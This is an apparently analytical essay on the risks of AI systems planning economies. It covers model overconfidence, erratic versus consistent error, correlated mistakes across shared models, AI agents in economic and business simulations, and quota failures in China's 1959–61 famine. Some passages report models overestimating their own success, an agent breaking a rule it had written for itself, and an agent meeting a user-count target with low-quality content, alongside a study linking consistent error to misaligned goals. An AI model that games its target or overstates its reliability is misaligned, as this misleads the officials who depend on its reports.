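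The example treats every task alike. An agent with good discrimination could do better by acting only on the tasks where it was likely to succeed, even if its average estimate was too high. An agent with discrimination of 0.58, as GPT had on review, would gain little from choosing tasks this way.

Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, and a model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more contracts and earned more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices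 and made about zero profit. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even though it could see its past failures.

The threshold for acting rises with the stakes. If a wrong action does L times as much harm as a right one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the probability p of being right is above L / (L + 1). If a bad quota does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, the system needs a success rate above 99 percent. At 98 percent, the average quota would do net harm about equal to the benefit of one good quota. Such a small difference in reliability is hard to verify. To be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a single failure. That is feasible for tax assessments, but with one national harvest a year it would take 300 years. For rare decisions with very high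 stakes, a ministry therefore can't establish from experience alone that the system is reliable enough to act by itself. AI systems now do well in forecasting contests, but contest scores are averages over many questions, so a system can score well and still badly misjudge a critical drought.

### Erratic and consistent error

Suppose the true harvest is 7 million tonnes. One forecaster says 10 million every time a ministry runs it. Another says 4 million half the time and 10 million the other half. Both miss by 3 million tonnes on every run, so each has a mean squared error of 9. The first forecaster's error is all bias, the distance between its average answer and the truth. The second forecaster's average answer is exactly right, and its error is all variance, the spread of its answers around their average. In general,

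mean squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula to calculate the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". This share is 0 for the forecaster that always predicts 10 million and 1 for the one that alternates. In most tests, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. The questions came from science and general-knowledge exams, software repair tasks and questionnaires about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

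Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that errors become more erratic as models reason longer or take more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, they split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more erratic. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat more erratic ones on the hardest, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

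Averaging reduces erratic error. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. In the grain example, averaging many runs of the second forecaster gives about 7 million tonnes, while the first gives 10 million however many runs are averaged. A ministry can average 32 runs of a forecast before it sets a quota, but Hägele and colleagues consider this remedy impractical for agents that act in the world, because an action such as collecting the grain can't be repeated and averaged.

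In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that the paper's measure gives variance as a share of error, not the amount of error, so a model that is almost always right can have a very high share. RobertM also reads the results on model size as mixed at best. In reply, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the relationship with size is complicated but called the link with task length "extremely robust". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what that link means. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions and not from the models. Whatever the cause, if long, difficult tasks produce erratic mistakes, an agent that plans a season of grain purchases for a ministry will make them.

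Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in newer models too. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0. Scores were low across all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also gave different results when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning. An agency that used such a model could treat two equivalent applications differently because the applicants worded them differently.

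Testing can miss erratic errors. If a fault appears in 1 run out of 100, a tester who runs the system 50 times has a 61 percent chance of never seeing it. A system that makes 20,000 decisions a day would make the mistake about 200 times a day. These mistakes affect different people, though, and some cancel out in sums such as total food needs. A consistent error is easier to find, since a single test on the right case will reveal it. If nobody tests that case, the error affects everyone in the same situation and the harm adds up.

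Hägele and colleagues associate consistent error with misalignment, reasoning that a system with the wrong goal will keep producing the same unwanted result. RobertM rightly objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a wrong inclination. An honest false belief also produces consistent error, as when a forecasting system overestimates every harvest. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one faulty income calculation in case after case without any AI goal. So a ministry that finds its system making the same mistake everywhere still has to work out whether the goal, the data or the method is at fault.

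### One mistake in a thousand offices

Repeating a mistake within one office is bad enough, but a shared model can also spread it across a country. Suppose 1,000 district offices set grain quotas, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting its quota badly wrong in a given year. On average, 50 offices will be wrong. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is

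√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

so in nearly every year the number of wrong offices will be between 30 and 70. Now suppose all 1,000 use one model, which has a 5 percent chance of being wrong everywhere. The average is still 50, but no year looks like the average. In 19 years out of 20, every office is right, and in the other year all 1,000 are wrong. The standard deviation is 218.

The same average number of mistakes can do much more harm when the mistakes are shared, because the districts can no longer help one another. Suppose a wrong quota leaves a district 50 tonnes short of food, while a correct one leaves it with 5 tonnes to spare. If 50 of 1,000 districts get wrong quotas independently, they are 2,500 tonnes short in total, and the other districts have 4,750 tonnes to spare, which is enough to cover the shortage. If all 1,000 get wrong quotas because of a shared mistake, the country is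 50,000 tonnes short and no district has food to spare.

Most real cases lie somewhere between complete independence and a single shared answer. If the errors of any two offices have a correlation of ρ, then n offices vary together about as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

equivalent independent offices = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between offices | Standard deviation around an average of 50 | Equivalent independent offices |
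|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 10 |
| 1 | 218 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between offices' errors removes most of the protection that comes from having many offices. If the correlation is 0.1, which would be hard to notice by comparing two offices, 1,000 offices provide about as much diversity as ten independent ones.

Sharing a model also has advantages. If the shared model is wrong 1 percent of the time and the separate offices were wrong 5 percent of the time, the average number of wrong quotas drops from 50 to 10. Engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, and they may hear about it sooner because any of 1,000 offices could report it. But a ministry often finds bad decisions by looking for districts that stand out, and this method doesn't reveal a mistake that affects every district equally.

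An individual office has little reason to consider the risk of shared mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would. A platform such as the UAE's FedAI could create this problem inside one government if most agencies build their agents on the same model.

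### Whether different models make different mistakes

Running several copies of a model provides little diversity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated betting markets in which agents answered sets of 50 questions. The errors of two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the study doesn't show that the group did worse, but it gives no evidence that the extra nine agents helped. The models came from four families, including Mistral, GLM-4 and Llama, and newer models may behave differently.

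Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback, and similar designs.

Those correlations are less alarming than they look, because the study calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and guess independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 points. On questions where yes and no are equally likely, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8, because both errors include the same outcomes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related point about agreement. Two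 models that are each right 80 percent of the time should agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions if their mistakes are independent. If both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, they will agree far more often, even without copying each other.

A shared AI model deserves blame only for making errors more correlated than they would otherwise be. If a drought takes everyone by surprise, separate offices staffed by people would have made the same mistake, so moving to a shared model adds nothing to the danger. One way to look for extra correlation is to check whether models give the same wrong answer when several wrong answers are possible, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

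Agreement between models can give false reassurance. Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted, before any work began, whether attempts at the 100 programming tasks would succeed. They agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those agreements were correct. Most of the agreement probably came from shared optimism, since models that always predict success will always agree. When the researchers told the agents to look for bugs in the finished patches, the three agreed on only 44 percent of tasks, and 38 percent of those agreements were correct. A ministry that ran three models and acted whenever their initial predictions agreed would have acted in most cases, usually on a wrong prediction.

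Governments may be able to use more diverse models without giving up accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research on "model multiplicity", the finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different results in individual cases. A government could use different models in different districts, or run several models on the same district and send disagreements to a person. Either approach would cost more to test and maintain, and would give little protection if all the models relied on the same inflated harvest reports.

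## How AI performs when it plans or runs an economy

Good results in programming or mathematics are weak evidence that an AI system can plan an economy, because the effects of economic policy are slower to appear and harder to isolate. A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds whether a patch works, but a government that changes a tax or a grain quota may wait months or years for the full effect. By then the weather, prices and people's plans have changed too, and the government never sees what would have happened under a different policy.

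Slow feedback also makes it hard to train a system for the job. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) proposes a way to train a language model to choose monetary and fiscal policy in six simulated economies. One of its methods compares several complete attempts from the same starting point. This method gives every decision in a good attempt the same credit, even the bad ones, and the model learns nothing if all the attempts end equally well. The preferred method also estimates how promising the situation is at each step, so it can credit decisions separately.

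Dubey and colleagues also warn of an "inaction ravine". If a policy costs something now and helps only several quarters later, a system can learn that doing little is safest before it discovers the benefit. Importing grain as insurance against a bad harvest also has early costs and late benefits.

### Why economies are hard to plan

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could have the knowledge needed to allocate resources well. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises his reasoning that this knowledge is scattered across society in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and often changes too quickly for anyone to collect and use. Some of it is also tacit, meaning that people can act on it but can't easily put it into words. For example, a farmer may sense from the look of a field that it will yield poorly, which a planner's forms would not record.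 Prices let other people respond to such knowledge without having it. If the farmers in one valley expect a poor crop and hold on to their grain, the price rises and bakers elsewhere use less.

One reply is that computers can now do much of what Hayek thought impossible. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, traces this debate from Oskar Lange, who proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, to Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who argued that modern computers make detailed planning feasible. The basic calculation is

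x = Ax + d

where d is what households need, A is a table of how much of each good it takes to make a unit of every other good, and x is how much the country must produce. Suppose a tonne of grain takes 0.1 tonnes of grain as seed and 0.2 barrels of fuel, while a barrel of fuel takes 0.1 barrels of fuel to produce. To supply households with 90 tonnes of grain and 70 barrels of fuel, the country must produce 100 of each.

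A computer can solve the same problem for a very large number of goods, so the size of the calculation is no longer a strong objection. Satellite images and sales records also supply data that planners in 1945 lacked, and language models can use written reports that don't fit into a table. But the plan still depends on the accuracy of the figures in the table. If nobody reports that the roads have deteriorated and that a tonne of grain now takes 0.29 barrels of fuel, the same plan leaves households with 61 barrels instead of 70, and more computing power doesn't prevent the error.

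Robert Lucas raised a different problem in 1976. People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Suppose a ministry's records show that farmers sell most of their grain in autumn, and the ministry starts offering a higher price in spring to attract the rest. Farmers will learn to wait for spring, and the autumn supply that the plan relied on will shrink. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that the problem is less serious when a policy change is small and brief, because people may take a long time to notice it. A government that redesigns its policies around AI, as the UAE intends to, can't count on people being slow to notice.

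Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. If a ministry rewards districts for the weight of grain they deliver, some will deliver wet grain because it weighs more. The law also applies when nobody cheats, as in the earlier example of a grain system told to maximise tonnes purchased.

### AI agents as the people in an economy

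In some experiments, AI agents act as the workers and shoppers in an economy, and in others, an agent governs one. Only the second kind directly tests AI administration. The first kind still matters because governments may test policies on simulated populations, and AI agents may come to make many everyday economic decisions.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 AI agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. The researchers used 91 runs, most lasting two simulated weeks, and accounted for every rupee.

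When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about 3.07 times as much on average. Wages were only 3 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance, so they fell from 90 percent of revenue to 20 percent. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 items on their menus.

In other runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still held 96.7 percent of the money. By two estimates they spent 3 to 4 percent of it, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall, although studies of people often follow them for months. The difference matters because one person's spending is another's income. If everyone who receives money spends a share m of it, each rupee granted leads to

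m + m² + m³ + … = m / (1 − m)

rupees of spending. A grant of 5,000 rupees leads to about 208 rupees of spending if m is 4 percent, and about 2,700 if m is 35 percent. A ministry that tried to end a recession by giving money to agents like these would achieve very little.

All 100 agents in a run used the same model, so their hoarding was a shared error of the kind described in the previous section. Switching to another model changed every outcome the researchers measured and lowered median wealth by 23 percent. The agents were also slow to learn from failure. Between 94 and 97 percent of their invitations to talk failed, usually with a message that they were already in too many conversations, but the agents showed no measurable shift to other actions.

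The town experiment supports only limited conclusions. Regmi and colleagues used two small open models and only nine random starting points for each main condition. Prices were sticky partly by design, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. The researchers didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have fixed the problem. Nobody governed the town, and no agent had the job of keeping money moving.

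Short trials of the town can also mislead. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the start and the end, so a researcher who stopped then would have concluded that the distribution of wealth was fixed. The correlation dropped to 0.83 in runs of 12 weeks and to 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more lifelike economy, in which language models run the households, firms and government. The simulation reproduced several textbook patterns, including Okun's law (unemployment rises as output falls) and Engel's law (poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food). The models' training data presumably described these patterns, so reproducing them is weak evidence that the agents would respond realistically to a new policy. It is even weaker evidence that an AI could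 set monetary policy, because SimCity's central bank sets interest rates by a fixed formula.

### AI agents in charge of a business

Managing a firm is closer to administration, since one agent makes a long series of decisions that affect one another. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had each of 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent chose contracts and assigned eight employees to them. About a third of the clients were unreliable, and their jobs grew to at least three times the stated amount of work once the agent accepted them. The agent could discover this only from its record of missed deadlines. It could see only the last 20 turns of its history, so it had to keep notes in a file to remember anything older.

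Each model had three attempts. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more money than they started with, averaging over $1 million each. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven lost money. Failing to spot unreliable clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies, and half the models accepted jobs from those clients more often than if they had chosen at random.

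Some models wrote down a good rule and then broke it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one job at a time, but it accepted four on the next turn and averaged about seven at once. This may be partly because every model had instructions to run several jobs at once when possible. But those instructions don't explain why Grok 4.20, with only enough money left for six days, took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one. A ministry can't assume that an agent will act on its own analysis, even if the analysis is right.

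He and colleagues made the task difficult on purpose, and developers have since released stronger models. The results are also less reassuring for a ministry, which can keep making bad decisions for as long as it has money and authority, without the bankruptcy that stops a badly managed start-up.

*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three simulated businesses: selling goods from vending machines, freelancing and running an online content platform. These are the average results for four of the models.

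| Model | Vending: net worth | Freelancing: income | Platform: daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,272 | 2,697 | 1,396 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 | 1,816 | 1,194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,844 | 242 | 1,595 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 | 1,434 | 1,096 |

No model was best at everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the average of three human experts on the platform, 1,595 daily users to 1,404, but earned less as a freelancer than any other model in the main comparison. The experts had only 15 minutes to practise, and the platform was the simplest of the three businesses, with one choice among four actions each day. The result still counts in AI's favour, because neither the experts nor the models knew the platform's rules. Sonnet won by publishing about twice as much content as the runner-up, at lower quality. That was the right strategy for attracting daily users, but it would have misled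 an owner who used daily users to measure how good the platform was, an example of Goodhart's law.

Performance also depended on the size of the business and the tools around the model. Gemini 3 Pro's average net worth in the vending business fell from 14,090 with the smallest range of products to 11,272 with the largest, although more products should have allowed more profit. Adding a memory of past episodes raised average net worth with the largest range to about 18,900. An agency that tests a system in one small office may learn little about how it will perform across a country or with a different memory.

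### AI agents in the place of government

The experiments that most resemble AI administration have produced some of the most favourable results. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), an AI planner set income tax rates for 100 simulated workers, who then decided how many hours to work. The planner divided the revenue equally among them and tried to maximise a measure of welfare that gave more weight to low earners.

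The researchers compared its tax rates with the results of a well-known method by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In its simple form, the best tax rate on an extra dollar of income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value that society places on extra income for people above that level, a is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and e measures how strongly people reduce their taxable income when they keep less of it. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 62 percent. If e is really 0.5, the best rate is 44 percent. Lucas's objection applies here because e can change when the tax rate does. The AI planner changed the rates, observed the results and tried again, rather than relying on a fixed estimate.

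With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93 percent compared with the actual federal rates. A search near the planner's rates found others that raised it by 114 percent. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10 to 35 percent of the Saez optimum. They report an improvement on Saez in their abstract, but the planner fell short of it in both of their main comparisons. The federal rates are also easy to beat, because Congress didn't design them to maximise this measure. But the planner used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was already old at the time of the study, so a current model might well do better.

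The planner did much worse when it changed taxes too often. It reached 62 percent of the best available welfare when it changed them every 8 steps of the simulation, compared with 90 percent when it waited 128 steps. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust, so a planner that acted sooner was learning from incomplete reactions. These workers had fixed skills and could respond only by working more or less. A real finance ministry would have to wait for people to change careers, move abroad or find ways to lower their tax bills, and it wouldn't know when they had finished adjusting.

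In *Economic World Model* (2026), Mi, Ming and colleagues let an AI agent try policies in a simulator before choosing one. The simulator combines a standard economic model with household behaviour learned from American consumer surveys. In tests on tax policy, the agent either chose taxes directly or proposed several options, simulated each and picked one. GDP at the end of an 11-year run was 8.89 percent higher when the agent simulated its options first, or 10.29 percent higher when the run included an epidemic. For pension policy, the gains were 2.05 and 2.69 percent respectively.

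The agent also pursued other targets effectively, sometimes with serious side effects. In one case its target was the balance of the pension fund, which the researchers used as a proxy for sustainability. Simulating first led it to raise the average contribution rate from 9.4 to 17.5 percent. The balance grew by 87 percent, but people worked less and GDP fell by 2.5 percent. A government that wanted affordable pensions might consider that a bad trade-off.

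### Errors in the simulator

All those GDP gains were simulated. The agent used the simulator to choose a policy, and the researchers used the same simulator to judge that policy, so any error in the simulator would have affected both the choice and the judgment.

The tax result is especially vulnerable to such an error because the extra GDP came largely from people working more. By the end of the run, they worked 13 percent more hours than under the taxes the agent chose directly. Changes in individuals' hours are one of the things the simulator predicts poorly. Its error was 0.94, on a scale where always guessing the average change scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 0. Individual errors can cancel out in a national total, and the simulator's one-year forecast of output in 2024 was within 0.8 percent of the true figure. But the simulator bases households' habits on surveys taken between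 2014 and 2018 and keeps those habits the same whatever the tax system, which is the assumption Lucas warned against.

Another simulator might support the opposite policy. Mi and colleagues tested heavy government borrowing in the first few years in both their own simulator and an established model by the economist Mark Gertler. Consumption rose in both, but output rose by 0.1 percent in their simulator and fell by 0.5 percent in Gertler's model. A ministry with only one of these models wouldn't know that the results differed. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish which model is right, because no one can observe what would have happened under a policy a country didn't adopt.

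Fernández Salguero compared a computer planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries, using a design that favoured the planner. The planner used the full table of what each industry needs, while the firms in the markets didn't. In a typical case, about 41 percent of industries had no firm at all, and the program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. It also did better in a further 100 simulated economies, but repeating the test didn't remove the bias. Fernández Salguero says the results don't establish that planning is superior.

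Testing more policies in a simulator can make its errors more dangerous. Suppose ten policies would all leave GDP unchanged, but the simulator's estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percent. On average, the policy that looks best will appear to raise GDP by about 3 percent. With 100 policies, the apparent gain is about 5 percent. An AI planner can test far more policies than a human staff can, so it has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of an error in the simulator.

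A government can reduce this risk by using several simulators with different assumptions and by trying a policy in a few districts first. Dubey and colleagues expect training in several simulators to help a system cope with an unfamiliar one, but they don't expect it to remove errors in the simulators themselves. The simulators may also all assume that the data is honest. The tax planner in *LLM Economist* received the workers' true incomes. A real planner depends on reports from people who may have strong reasons to falsify them, as local officials did under China's grain quotas.

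## Fixed quotas and false reports: the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 was the deadliest in history. It killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years. By then the state controlled nearly all the country's grain. It had merged family farms into communes, closed private grain markets and banned private stores. After each autumn harvest, officials took the state's share for the cities, for export and for reserves, and communal kitchens fed the peasants from what was left. The state also stopped peasants from moving away, so when a kitchen ran out of food, the peasants it fed had no legal way to get more.

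### How much food there was

Harvest and procurement totals don't support the obvious explanation for the famine, that the state left the countryside too little grain. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) adds up both for 19 provinces, which had 77 percent of China's population and about 87 percent of the famine deaths.

| Harvest | Grain (million tonnes) | Share taken by the state | Food left per rural person (calories a day) |
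|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 2,842 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 2,168 |

Deaths peaked in 1960, when people were living on the 1959 harvest. The countryside kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day from that harvest, almost three times the 804 that Meng and colleagues estimate would have prevented high mortality. The 804 figure is low, and they acknowledge there is little evidence on how few calories keep people alive. But 2,329 is also well above the 1,871 calories they estimate for heavy labour and healthy child development. The state would have had to take 73 percent of the harvest, about three times the recorded share, to bring the rural average down to 804.

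If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far less than others. Between 1958 and 1960, the death rate rose from 9.4 to 18.4 per thousand in Jiangsu province and from 12.3 to 68.6 in neighbouring Anhui. *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017) reports that one person in five died in the worst counties in 1960.

### Why productive regions lost more people

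Meng and colleagues found that provinces that grew more grain per head suffered more in the famine. Officials had falsified harvest figures during the Great Leap, so the researchers estimated what each province had really grown. They used data from other years to work out how harvests depended on rainfall, temperature, soil, land area and rural population, then applied the same relationship to the famine years. In normal years, grain production per head had no clear connection with death rates. During the famine, their estimates imply that a province with twice as much grain per head as another had about 10 percent more deaths.

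Death records may also be false, so they checked the result with the 1990 census, counting the survivors born in each year in 511 counties. Counties with good conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years. Political zeal doesn't explain the pattern either, since the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous in carrying out the Great Leap. The result fits Amartya Sen's view that famines are mainly failures of distribution, but it differs from market famines, in which the places with the least grain are usually the hungriest.

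Meng and colleagues trace the reversal to two features of the procurement quotas. The quotas were progressive, meaning the state took a larger share from more productive regions. They were also inflexible, since the government set them early in the year and could not easily change them after the harvest. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the government worked from figures at least two years old.

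The following example shows how these features can starve a productive region. Two regions have equal populations, and each person needs 195 kg of grain a year. All figures are in kilograms per person.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
| Quota | 150 | 50 |
| Food the plan would leave | 250 | 250 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 340 | 255 |
| Production gap | 60 | 45 |
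| Food actually left | 190 | 205 |

The production gap is the expected harvest minus the actual one. Because the quota stays the same, the whole gap comes out of the region's food:

food left = food the plan would leave − production gap

A loses more grain from the same percentage fall because it expected a larger harvest. A grows 85 kg more per person than B and still goes hungry, but there is enough grain for everyone. The two harvests add up to 595 kg and the state takes 200, which leaves 395. If the state had taken 142.5 kg from A and 57.5 kg from B, each would have kept 197.5 kg and the cities would have received the same amount.

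The size of the drop in harvests matters too. If harvests had dropped by 13 percent, A would have kept 198 kg and everyone would have had enough, so a system like this can run for years without its weakness becoming apparent. If they had dropped by 20 percent, equal sharing would have left only 180 kg each, and the state could have prevented hunger only by taking less or sending grain back.

The real differences in production must have been much larger than in the example. About 82 kg of grain a year provides 804 calories a day, while the countryside kept an average of 237 kg per person after the 1959 harvest. Production gaps between whole provinces were too small to explain such hunger alone. But provinces divided their quotas among prefectures, and prefectures among counties, so the same mistake could recur at each level. Meng and colleagues lacked the data to measure production gaps within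 provinces.

### How many deaths the quotas explain

To estimate how many people died because of the quotas, Meng and colleagues calculated the gap between the government's forecast and the actual harvest for every province and year from 1954 to 1964. They assumed that the government made its forecast by projecting the harvest from two years earlier forward at the recent rate of growth. Death rates were normal where harvests met or exceeded the forecast. Where harvests fell short, death rates generally rose with the size of the gap. With no gap, the model predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine.

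The extra deaths predicted from the gaps came to 32 to 43 percent of those in the records, depending on which other influences the model allowed for. Most of the predicted deaths arose because some provinces had larger gaps than others. If every province had had the average gap of about 15 kg per person, the model predicts that death rates would have stayed close to normal.

The estimate combines the harm from taking too much grain with the harm from sending relief too late, because the data can't separate them. It also depends on comparisons between only 19 provinces, which may have differed in ways the model leaves out. Kasahara and Li used county records to make finer comparisons within provinces. For each factor they examined, they estimated how many fewer excess deaths there would have been in 1960 if that factor alone had been the same in 1959 as in 1957.

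| What stays as it was in 1957 | Reduction in excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 61% |
| Agricultural output | 45% |
| Procurement policy | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

These percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap. Exports raised procurement, for example, and bad weather reduced output. The 27 percent figure is closest to Meng and colleagues' estimate, but the two studies compared the famine with different scenarios. Kasahara and Li's scenario was a policy no more rigid and progressive than in 1957, while Meng and colleagues' was quotas that followed the harvest exactly. Both results imply that the quotas were an important cause but that most of the deaths had other causes.

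Kasahara and Li also found that death rates rise faster and faster as food runs out, so taking 10 kg of food from a hungry county kills more people than taking the same amount from a well-fed one. They estimate that excess deaths would have been 6 percent lower if the state had exported just as much but taken none of it from the hungriest fifth of counties.

The quotas also helped to shrink later harvests. According to *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001), harvests first fell because the government moved workers from farming to industry, including 16.4 million whom it recruited to the cities in 1958. High quotas then left the remaining farmers too hungry to work properly, so the next harvest fell further. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005), a later version of the same research, attributes 61 percent of the fall in output to diverted resources and excessive procurement. The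 earlier version put the share at over 80 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Competing to report the biggest harvest

The government's forecasts were wrong partly because its officials lied to it. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a contest among local officials in 1958 to announce record yields. On 8 June, a commune in Henan claimed about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. Other places soon claimed more, and by September the highest claim was 64 tonnes. The highest claim for rice was about 450 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kg per square metre.

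Fan and colleagues have figures for 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their total harvest in 1958. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13 percent. Sichuan reported twice its real harvest and Shandong four times. A planner who knew that officials exaggerated still couldn't correct the figures with a simple rule. Halving every report would have corrected Sichuan's figure but left Shandong's at twice its true harvest and Jilin's at just over half.

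The central government tried to allow for exaggeration. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes for the national harvest and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million, so even Tan's guaranteed minimum was almost twice the real figure.

The leaders believed they had too much grain, so they cut the area sown with it from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports rose to 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of any year in the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues also describe a change in how the state set quotas. From 1955 to 1957 it used yields from previous years, but in 1958 it switched to estimates of the coming harvest, so exaggerated estimates could directly raise the quotas.

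In the example, suppose false reports raise region A's expected harvest from 400 to 440 kg. A planner who still means to leave the region 250 kg sets the quota at 190. Region A still harvests 340 kg but keeps only 150, so its shortage grows from 5 to 45 kg per person.

Officials had good reason to exaggerate harvests. In early 1958, Mao attacked senior colleagues who wanted slower growth, and the party purged some provincial leaders for being too cautious and promoted supporters of his policies. Before the Great Leap, local leaders had often underreported grain so they could keep more for their villages or themselves, but many began to overreport it once the government rewarded record harvests.

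The targets were unrealistic. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, examined the grain yields that the central government demanded from 1958. The targets depended on a county's location, so Liu and Zhou could look for sudden differences between neighbouring counties with different targets. They found that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, a very large effect given that the national death rate that year was about 25 per thousand. Higher targets led to excessive procurement, so they did harm even if nobody believed they could be met.

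Researchers disagree more about the role of individual ambition. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), Kung and Chen argued that officials hoping for promotion pursued radical policies and took more grain. Meng and colleagues cite Kung and Chen's estimate that radicalism explains about 16 percent of the deaths. But in 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available, so the 16 percent figure shouldn't carry much weight. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung used a different method, comparing officials ranked near the line between alternate and full membership of the party's Central Committee, and again found that political status affected how much grain officials procured.

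### Why relief took two years

Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. The central government took some measures in the summer of 1960, but it didn't send large amounts of grain to the countryside until 1961, when deaths fell to about 2 million. Fan and colleagues argue that the central government took so long to correct course because it didn't know how bad the famine was.

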